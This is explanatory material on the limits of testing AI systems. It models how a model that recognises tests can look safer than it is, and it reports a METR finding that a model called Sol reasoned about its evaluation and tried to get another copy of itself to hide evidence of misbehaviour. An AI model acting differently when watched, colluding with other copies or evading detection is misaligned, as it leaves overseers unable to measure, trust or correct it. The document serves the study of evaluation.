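A supplier couldn't quote expected loss as a single measure of trustworthiness for every buyer. The company needs separate error rates to calculate it, and another company that faced more attacks would rank the same two assistants in the opposite order. The amount of human review matters too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures, which could be useful if a person checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

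### When a system recognises a test

Tests are informative only if a system behaves in them as it does in real use. A language model that recognises a test may behave differently. Suppose an assistant recognises a share $d$ of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at its usual rate $f$ in the rest. The measured failure rate is then

$$f_{\text{test}} = (1-d)\,f.$$

A measured failure rate of 1% could come from an assistant that fails 1% of the time and never recognises a test, or from one that fails 10% of the time but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on those. Running more tests of the same kind makes the 1% estimate more precise but can't show which of these is true.

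METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to evade detection. It believes that pre-release tests alone cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

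Sending planted invoices through the normal channel makes them harder for the system to recognise as tests, and live monitoring covers real cases too. But a system could behave well until it meets a case that testers can't imitate, such as an unusually large payment that is clearly real. Until then, its outputs would be the same as those of a system that would handle that payment properly, so the two would score the same on any behavioural metric.
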